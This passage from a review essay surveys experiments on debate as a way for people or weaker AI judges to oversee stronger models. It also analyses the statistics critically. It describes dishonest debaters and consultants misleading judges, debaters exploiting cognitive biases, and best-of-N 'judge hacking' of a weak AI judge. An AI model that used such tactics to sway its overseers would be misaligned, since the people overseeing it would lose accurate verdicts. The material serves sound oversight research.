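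Or Ruth could believe that she may give the money to the clinic only if doing so breaks no duty. Suppose there are thirty duties, and Alice says that the gift would break none of them. She needs to be right about all thirty, so the sensitivity is 30. She could group the duties so that no single step exceeds the limit, but the lower bound of Li and colleagues applies to the whole argument. A checker who wants to be right 90% of the time would still need at least 24 answers.

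The opposite conclusion is much easier to test. If Alice says that giving the money away is wrong because it breaks the promise to Ruth's brother, her argument depends on one sub-claim. It therefore has a sensitivity of 1, the lowest possible, and Bob knows which claim to check. So under this view of morality, a debate can test a prohibition with one question but needs dozens to test a permission. A training run with a tight limit on sensitivity would tend to reward objections, even where the permissive answer is correct.

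A low sensitivity means that any error is easy to trace, but the conclusion can still be wrong. Here, tracing leads to the question of whether Ruth's promise binds her, and her answer depended on which debater spoke first.

Some moral knowledge may not break down into sub-claims. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often rightly confident in an answer that they couldn't justify to a layperson step by step, because they learned it from long experience. A hospice nurse may know that a family needs more time but have no argument for it that would withstand a hostile debater. A debater defending the nurse's view would have to invent a justification with a different structure from the real reason, and might be unable to find the flaws in it.

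When the reasons are nearly even, an honest debater may do best to make a weaker claim. With 50 reasons for the clinic, 49 for the memorial and a sensitivity limit of 4, Bob can reject any argument that more reasons favour the clinic. Alice could instead claim that between 26 and 74 of the 99 reasons favour the clinic. It would take at least 25 mistakes to make that false, so the sensitivity is 99/25, just under 4, and Bob has to let her argue it.

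## What experiments with human judges have found

The theorems assume a judge who gets simple questions right. Researchers studying how real people judge debates mostly use questions with known answers, so that they can count how often judges reach the correct one. The first such experiments with AI oversight in mind found no benefit from debate.

### Short debates that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a long passage to write one convincing argument for a right answer and another for a wrong one. Other people, who had not read the whole passage, read the arguments and chose between the answers. The arguments did not make these judges more accurate.

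The arguments in that experiment included no replies, which might have been the problem. Later the same year, the group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). People still did about as well without the arguments as with them, and the researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for this kind of question.

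### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues got a different result a year later, using questions from the same collection. They chose questions about science fiction stories that most people answered incorrectly after 45 seconds with the text but everyone answered correctly with unlimited time. Only the debaters could read the stories, but they could show the judge short verified quotations. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a debater and as a consultant, with people still judging.

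| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 sessions) |

When people did the arguing, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 did, there was no detectable difference, apparently because it was so bad at lying. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. So an opponent seems to become more useful as advocates become more skilled, which is desirable in a method for supervising strong models. But this pattern is based on only two levels of skill.

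The causes of error also differed between consultancy and debate. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the consultant to reveal the decisive passage. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence (46% of errors), and in a third of errors the judge ended the debate too early. Better debaters and more patient judges could fix both problems, though a better dishonest debater would also be harder to beat.

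Accuracy figures slightly overstate how well these judges did. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a judge who says 50–50 and stops immediately scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages in the other three conditions were worse than −1, ranging from −1.16 to −1.24. Confident mistakes lower scores sharply, since a judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer loses 4.3 points.

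The debate and consultancy groups were not perfectly matched either. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not come up with consultancy until June, and the participants changed over those months. Six of the nineteen participants were members of the research team.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with more persuasive AI debaters. Before each turn, a model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with 900 words in total. The researchers trained 30 judges, kept 21 of them, and collected 953 judgements in the test phase.

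| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In this experiment, human judges were more accurate with debate between AI models than with consultancy, whether they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not improve their accuracy in debate, which surprised the researchers. The judges' confidence was also a guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

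The most encouraging result came from AI judges. As Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. These results fit the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least for these stories and for models that developers had already trained to be fairly honest.

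### How much the hidden story explains

Carro and colleagues review this history and attribute the change from null to positive results to the debaters' access to a text that the judge could not read.

In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started out between 45% and 55% sure, and so had almost no prior opinion to unlearn. Judges also learned something true from every verified quotation. Even consultants, who had strong reason to mislead, revealed enough of the story to raise judges' accuracy well above chance. In debates, an opponent made it hard to leave out the passage that mattered. Human debaters revealed only about 3.5% of a story on average, which was usually enough for the judge to reach the right answer.

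The hidden text cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges in the 2022 experiments had not read the full passage either. The later debates were also longer, the judges had more practice, and the comparison was different. Parrish and colleagues compared judging with arguments to judging without them, while Michael and colleagues compared two advocates with one. Khan and colleagues made both comparisons, and debate did better in each.

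Verified quotation probably matters as much as secrecy. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not tell. They expect useful debates to need some equivalent of these quotes, such as trusted sources or experimental data.

### Checking a model that is usually right

A judge who has never seen the story cannot have a strong opinion about it, but in practice, people who supervise an AI system will often know its answer and believe that the system is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this belief affects supervisors' judgement.

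Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later went through the transcripts for the general-knowledge questions. They found that correct answers followed shorter conversations (4.5 turns on average, against 5.6 for wrong answers), and that people did best when they had not talked to the model at all. This suggests that the improvement may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise believing the model, rather than from catching its mistakes. It doesn't prove that talking did any harm, because harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations.

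An example with invented numbers shows how well this can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and has to guess the rest from four options, while the model gets 75% right on every kind of question. The person alone would get about 47 right, and the model alone would get 75. A person who answers the 30 and copies the model on the other 70 would get 82 or 83 right without checking anything. If the model gave deliberately false answers to those 70 questions, this person would accept all of them.

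In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read a one-turn debate, with an argument for each answer, were right 73% of the time. No group did better than the model they were supposed to be checking, though the debate may have helped slightly.

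The main experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to each answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For every question, the freelancers made a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched online for about 20 minutes, which adds up to about 16 hours of research per person. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

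People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74% (p = 0.19). GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted them all without research would have done at least as well as the average participant.

More worryingly, participants were surer of the model's answer after the research than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research was of some use. But many seem to have treated a failure to find contrary evidence as evidence that the answer was right. One participant, having found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote: "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Experts later judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to point a layperson towards the error.

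This experiment did not test full debate, which gives somebody a reason to find the contrary evidence that these people missed. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their results reveal little about stronger protocols. Their criticism of the usual baseline is harder to dismiss. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any oversight protocol had outperformed open consultancy, where a frontier model defends whichever answer it believes.

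In the study by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the stories got 92.5% of questions right, while people who judged debates got 88%. A person who simply trusted an honest model would therefore probably have done better than a person who watched two models argue. Trust only works if the model is honest, though, and debate is meant for models whose honesty nobody can confirm. Even so, debate's ten-point lead over a consultant that lies half the time doesn't show that debate improves on what developers would otherwise do.

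### Debating against what the judge already believes

Carro and colleagues' October 2026 experiment is the most direct test so far of whether debate can correct a mistaken belief. It covers ten technologies that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The researchers avoided more familiar subjects partly because *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had already tested claims about COVID-19 and the climate.

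Each participant first chose which of two broad statements was true, for example whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between two corresponding narrower statements. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the other was that it only funded research and then gave up. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the participant chose again. About half of the participants in each condition believed the false broad statement.

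In this experiment, one debater said that Concorde had flown passengers, the other insisted that reliable supersonic flight had never been achieved, and the judge was told not to look anything up. Nobody had a hidden text or could verify a quotation.

Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after judging a debate, 38 were right before (41.3%) and 53 after (57.6%). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests in the study, was 0.028. In consultancy, 41 of 80 people were right before (51.25%) and 39 after (48.75%). They changed their minds more often than the debate judges did, but 18 switched from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Their accuracy didn't improve, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than in debate.

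This is good evidence that debate corrected more beliefs than it damaged, but weaker evidence that people end up reliable. With 92 judges, a final score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from chance, and among those who started with the false broad belief, only 44% were right at the end. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The difference between the final scores alone, 53 out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy, could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.25 on a simple test).

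#### Does the correction spread?

If a debate really changes what someone believes about supersonic aircraft, it should also change their answers to related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate about one sub-question and then answered a different sub-question about the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the question after it.

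The evidence is thin for the paper's claim that this benefit transfers. The adjusted p-value for the final score is 1.0, which gives no reason to rule out chance. People answered different questions before and after, and the questions may not have been equally hard. The main argument for transfer is that final scores in the two debate conditions were almost identical. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so a large loss in transfer would have been easy to miss.

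#### Voting and discussion

The highest human scores came from groups. After the experiment, the researchers sorted people who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). When all votes counted equally, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

These groups were hypothetical and reused individuals' answers from the other debate conditions, so they don't independently confirm the main result. Condorcet's theorem would also predict much of the gain. Across those conditions, about 59% of individuals were right after a debate. If three such people erred independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time. Before the debate, slightly fewer than half of individuals were right, so voting lowered the groups' starting score below the individuals'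 and made the improvement look larger.

Discussing the debate in small groups did not make judges more accurate. Among the 127 judges who did so, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose by about five points. Earlier theoretical work had suggested juries as a defence against judge hacking, and this result favours juries whose members vote separately. The experiment did not test the defence itself, because these debaters had not trained to exploit judges.

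#### AI judges reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models, without telling them what to believe beforehand:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

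\* Statistically significant change.

The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not. This fairly describes how their judgements changed, but most of these models were far more accurate than the people throughout. Their training data probably included the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to give up a right answer. Gemma, a small open model, lost a third of its accuracy, which is a bad sign for plans to have a cheap model do most of the judging.

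The researchers instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false broad belief, so that some would start out wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate widened the gap between the two groups. Judges with the true belief went from 91% to 93%, and judges with the false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false belief improved from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret, because the instructions told the model both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may just be following the first instruction.

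Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion made panels of copies of one model do worse, especially when the panel had to reach consensus. Judges in these panels tended to go along with the majority. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels varied both the models and the personal backgrounds the models were told to adopt, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

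### When one side plays on the judge's biases

In the experiments so far, both debaters argued in much the same style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one debater exploits a known bias in presenting its case. They tested four biases: anchoring to early information, overlooking fallacies, trusting jargon, and mistaking length for quality. The debates were about four detective stories, which the judges had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one of 68 debates, four of which were unmanipulated.

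Biased presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), whether that side was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect. The estimated effects of the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study doesn't show which of them matter.

The 8.6 points come from debates selected for having an effect, and ordinary debates would probably show less. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and had moved none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches the same as in the unmanipulated version, so no opponent had a chance to point out the trick. The experiment therefore doesn't test Irving and colleagues' main answer to manipulation, which is that the other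 debater will expose it.

When the first speaker's side used biased presentation, 67% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 50% when the second speaker's side used it. The 8.6 points are half of that gap. But in the unmanipulated debates, 71% chose the first speaker, so manipulation seems to have helped only the second speaker. This may be noise, since only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, but the study shows a difference between the two manipulated conditions more clearly than it shows that manipulation does harm compared with normal debate.

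Judges who said they were familiar with the bias used in their debate followed it as often as other judges did. Those who correctly spotted which side was using a bias chose that side less often (48% against 63%), but only 30% spotted it, and those who did were no better at finding the culprit.

Liu and colleagues report a large advantage for the first speaker. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. This would matter a good deal for someone like Ruth, who reached opposite verdicts depending on whether she first heard about the clinic or about the promise. But the order was fixed for each story, with the true accusation first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories differed greatly in difficulty, so the gap may come from the stories rather than the order. Separating the two would require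 running each debate in both orders.

Even in the unmanipulated debates, where biased presentation couldn't have misled them, judges identified the culprit about 51% of the time, no better than chance. This is perhaps the most sobering result, though it gets little discussion in the paper.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Evidence judges could check | Judges | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
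|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations | Practised, with feedback after each debate | 84% | 74% with an assigned consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | Trained and selected | 88% | 78% with an assigned consultant, 60% with no help |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | None supplied | Online recruits, four questions each | 73% | 75% for the model alone |
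| Carro and colleagues | None | Online recruits, one debate each | 57.6% | 41.3% for the same people beforehand |
| Liu and colleagues, unmanipulated debates | None, though debaters had orders not to invent facts | Online recruits, one debate each | About 51% | None without a debate |

The two high scores come from experiments in which debaters could prove what the text said. A judge who is unsure whom to believe can rely on verified quotations, but without them has to decide which of two fluent debaters sounds right. This is probably the most important difference, and it fits the theory, because the protocols of the last two sections require a debate to end at a question that the judge can answer. A quotation from the story often leads to such a question, but two conflicting claims about Concorde do not, unless the judge already knows the answer.

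The judges' experience may matter nearly as much as checkable evidence. Khan and colleagues spent weeks training their judges, and the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were mostly experienced debaters who learned the right answer after each session. The recruits in the two newest studies each judged only one debate. Since the studies with checkable evidence also had the practised judges, nobody can yet say how much each factor contributed. Knowing this would be useful because developers can train judges for any subject, but many subjects have nothing like a verified quotation.

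Judges' prior beliefs account for some of the rest. A judge who knows nothing about a story starts at 50%. Carro and colleagues deliberately included people who started out wrong, so the final score understates how much debate helped them. In the detective debates, the rival suspects were the innocent characters whom readers of the stories had most suspected, so a low score is less surprising.

Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, and Liu and colleagues found that verdicts shifted with the style of the argument. These findings are compatible, though they look the most opposed. The effect of style may matter more for training than you would expect from its size, because a model can learn to use a winning style in every debate.

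### What accuracy can say about values

In all of these experiments, a right answer existed before the debate began. Michael and colleagues describe their judges' task as working out which answer the question's author had in mind. They add that deployment would be different, because the right reading of a real user's ambiguous question depends on that user's situation, goals and values, which the debaters would have to know, infer or ask about. They also worry that debaters could persuade the user to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against the user's own interests.

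The results do bear on the factual parts of a value question. Debaters could settle whether the clinic's figures are reliable by quoting its audited accounts, and the studies with verified quotations suggest that Ruth would usually get it right. If she was wrong about what malaria treatment costs, the results of Carro and colleagues give some hope, but not much confidence, that a debate would correct her.

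We can learn very little from these experiments about how she should weigh the promise against the children. In the debate condition, 19 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. On a question of value, the same data would show only that 23 of 92 people had changed their minds. Carro and colleagues excluded subjective questions because a change of opinion doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

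Some of the methods would not carry over to questions of value. For example, Khan and colleagues chose their judges partly by how often they agreed with one another, which would exclude people with minority views on such questions.

The measure that Liu and colleagues used would carry over better. They counted how often verdicts followed the biased side, which doesn't require knowing who the culprit was. The same experiment would work on Ruth's question. If people favour the clinic noticeably more often when its debater uses more jargon, part of their verdict comes from the jargon and not from what they value.

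## What experiments with AI judges have found

A training run needs far more verdicts than people can give, so a weaker AI model has to give most of them. Researchers also use AI judges because nobody can yet test how well people judge superhuman debaters. They can instead pair a weak model with a strong one and hope that the gap between the two resembles the gap between a person and a superhuman debater. This is also cheap enough for very large experiments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million calls to AI models for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

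Apart from one training study mentioned for comparison, the experiments below did not train debaters on a language model's verdicts. Their results therefore show how well AI judges label answers, but not what a model would learn from those labels.

### Debates about handwritten digits

The first debate experiment with an AI judge used images rather than language. Irving and colleagues trained a small network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from a standard collection of images, given only a few bright pixels chosen at random. Two players who could see the whole image then each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. The players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge before each move.

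Shown six random pixels, the judge alone named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was demanding because the honest player got credit for an image only if it could beat opponents arguing for each of the nine wrong digits.

The liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. In another version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The honest player's success rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Human debaters later avoided commitment in a similar way, by using vague wording.

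Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which allowed players to reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to the dark gap where an 8 would have had ink. Players could not fake a pixel, so the judge had reliable evidence, like the verified quotations in the later experiments with hidden stories.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

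Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge lacks ability rather than information. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine collections. The judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. For three collections, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. For the other six, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

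Debate beat consultancy in all nine collections when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. The comparison with a judge answering alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
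| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even on the hidden-article questions, every judge did best when it was allowed to read the article. For the questions with nothing hidden, Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. On that reading, debate helped weaker judges slightly or not at all.

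The study also compared open consultancy with open debate, where one debater defends the answer it believes and the other has to oppose it. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted slightly fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets 75 out of 100 questions right. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong, so 70% of the verdicts are correct. In debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, so about 71% of the verdicts are correct. The accuracy is almost the same, but training on the consultancy verdicts would not favor right answers over wrong ones, because the judge accepts both at the same rate.

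Adding rounds or changing the order of turns made no clear difference to judges' accuracy, and stronger debaters improved it only slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step either had no effect or made the judge less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then ignored the debaters' better reasoning. Developers had trained all the debater models to be honest, which may have made them worse at lying.

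### When a critic helps

Newer models have produced larger gains. Elasky and colleagues compared their proposer–critic format, in which the critic may agree with the answer, with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The puzzles require working out a rule from example grids of coloured squares and applying it to a new grid. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer, and a program could check whether its verdict was right.

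They measured the verdicts with macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of answers given that verdict that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that receive it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect", so a judge that accepts every answer scores poorly. If 60.8% of the answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 for "incorrect" is zero.

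Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no detectable effect in the other two. The lower figure comes from rerunning one of the three with a simpler prompt, which cut its gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on mathematics:

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
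|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
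| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy and count successes in five of eight pairings. The "answer only" column, where the judge reads the answer without any defence of it, is arguably a better baseline because it is closest to how developers ordinarily use AI raters. Against that baseline, debate clearly helped in at most four pairings. In the gpt-oss maths pairing, consultancy made the judge worse and the critic only reversed that effect.

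#### The two conditions

In the original five pairings, debate helped when two conditions held, one of which was that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was only about as good at this as a judge who saw just the answer, so it could add little to the judge's own assessment. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

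Second, the judge had to check the criticism itself instead of taking it on trust. Elasky and colleagues read samples of the judges' written reasoning for correct verdicts. In the successful pairings, the judges checked the criticism themselves in at least 91% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

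An earlier version of the post by Elasky and colleagues describes one case in which a critic's correct objection persuaded the judge to reject a faulty program and one in which it did not. In the first, the program had to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program treated any s of at least n as possible. The critic replied that three points always give a total of at least 5, so the program would fail when n and s are both 3. The judge had accepted the program when it saw no criticism, but rejected it after working through this case. In the second, a critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, listed a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and confidently accepted the program.

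Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the results can't show whether either one matters alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability could explain the whole pattern. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge the small number and call their explanation a hypothesis.

They also suspect that much of the improvement came from judges "rubber stamping" the critic. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Harder questions may explain some of that drop, but the judges' overall scores in the successful pairings were also within three points of the critics' own. The high rates of checking don't rule out rubber stamping, since they cover only correct verdicts. A judge that simply follows the critic stops being useful if the critic is dishonest.

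One reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who splits its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which also rose in all five pairings they count as successes, by between 2.5 and 10.9 points. The reader also made an objection that is harder to answer, that a critic who is free to agree is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent, so the experiment provides little evidence about adversarial debate.

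Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the successful pairings of the original study. Judges reached the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. A developer who only wants labels could therefore stop after one criticism. Rebuttals may still matter in training, where Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that they helped a weakened judge.

Very weak judges may do better with a collaborative format than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step before a judge decided. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger tiers of judge.

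### Selecting the answers a judge likes best

Labelling a fixed set of answers is an easy test of a judge. Best-of-N selection is a harder test that still requires no training. A model writes N answers, and the researchers keep the one the judge scores highest. As N grows, the selected answer increasingly reflects tendencies in the judge's scoring, including its mistakes.

Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* applied debate to 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and computer-checked proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each criticism, which cost about $500 per question. The critic had to attack every solution, even a correct one. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the debates with one-word verdicts.

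On the ten programming questions, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best without hearing a critic increased the judge's approval but reduced accuracy. This is judge hacking, and it appeared with no more than 20 candidates. On the grid puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a weak judge can still provide a useful signal.

Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy on the programming questions. A rebuttal further improved accuracy on those questions and on the grid puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs. Optimising the critic as well, by selecting its most damaging criticisms, made no clear difference on average, although in the theory of debate both sides need to get stronger. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the questions may have been too easy to need a better critic. According to a follow-up comment on the post,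 most of the benefit of extra criticisms came from averaging over them, not from picking the harshest.

One published example shows that an inaccurate criticism can persuade this judge. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two endpoints, its formula gives 6. A weak criticism used the same figure, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A stronger one gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The post presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. The first step goes from the centre to an endpoint. Each trip back to the centre and out again takes two steps and reaches the other endpoint half the time, which adds four steps on average. The judge was right to reject the program, but both criticisms had the wrong answer.

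### Why more AI judges add little

A developer who distrusts a single AI judge might ask it several times, or ask several models, and take a majority vote. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly errors correlate within such juries. For repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means the votes are always wrong together. For MiniMax models, it was 0.66 to 0.71.

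A simplified example shows what this does to a vote. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. On 97% of the questions, all the judges repeat a single verdict, and on the other 3% they decide independently. This gives a correlation of 0.97. On the shared questions, the majority is right 80% of the time however many judges vote, so extra votes can help only with the remaining 3%:

| Judges | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with correlation 0.7 | Accuracy with correlation 0.97 |
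|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 82.9% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.3% | 80.4% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 86% | 80.6% |

Yang and colleagues report that the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time with one, three and five votes. The small gain is weaker evidence of correlated errors than it looks, because the model was choosing between two responses, and independent votes don't help a judge who is right less than half the time. The majority of five independent votes would have been right about 43% of the time. The comparison across all the juries of repeated votes is more convincing. Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the real accuracy by 8 or 9 points, while predictions that used the measured correlation missed by less than one point.

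Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* takes its title from a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models from seven developers, φ was 0.391, which gives about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

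Other studies of AI panels have had mixed results. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three language models repeated 73 of a specialised decision model's 84 most confident errors. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that panels usually improve judging, while debates among the judges often make it worse. Both findings can be true because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. Developers who don't know which judge is best may still benefit from a vote.

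### Whether AI judges make the same mistakes as people

The nine-judge study also gives some evidence that AI judges' errors overlap more than people's do. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the study counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. In about half of those cases, the models saw a contradiction where most people saw none. Groups of ten people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these tasks, about twice as many as the nine models.

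An AI judge can still agree well with people on average. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared human and AI ratings of debate speeches. Some models agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. Lower scores would matter if an answer needed a fixed score to be accepted, though they would matter little if a debater only had to beat an opponent.

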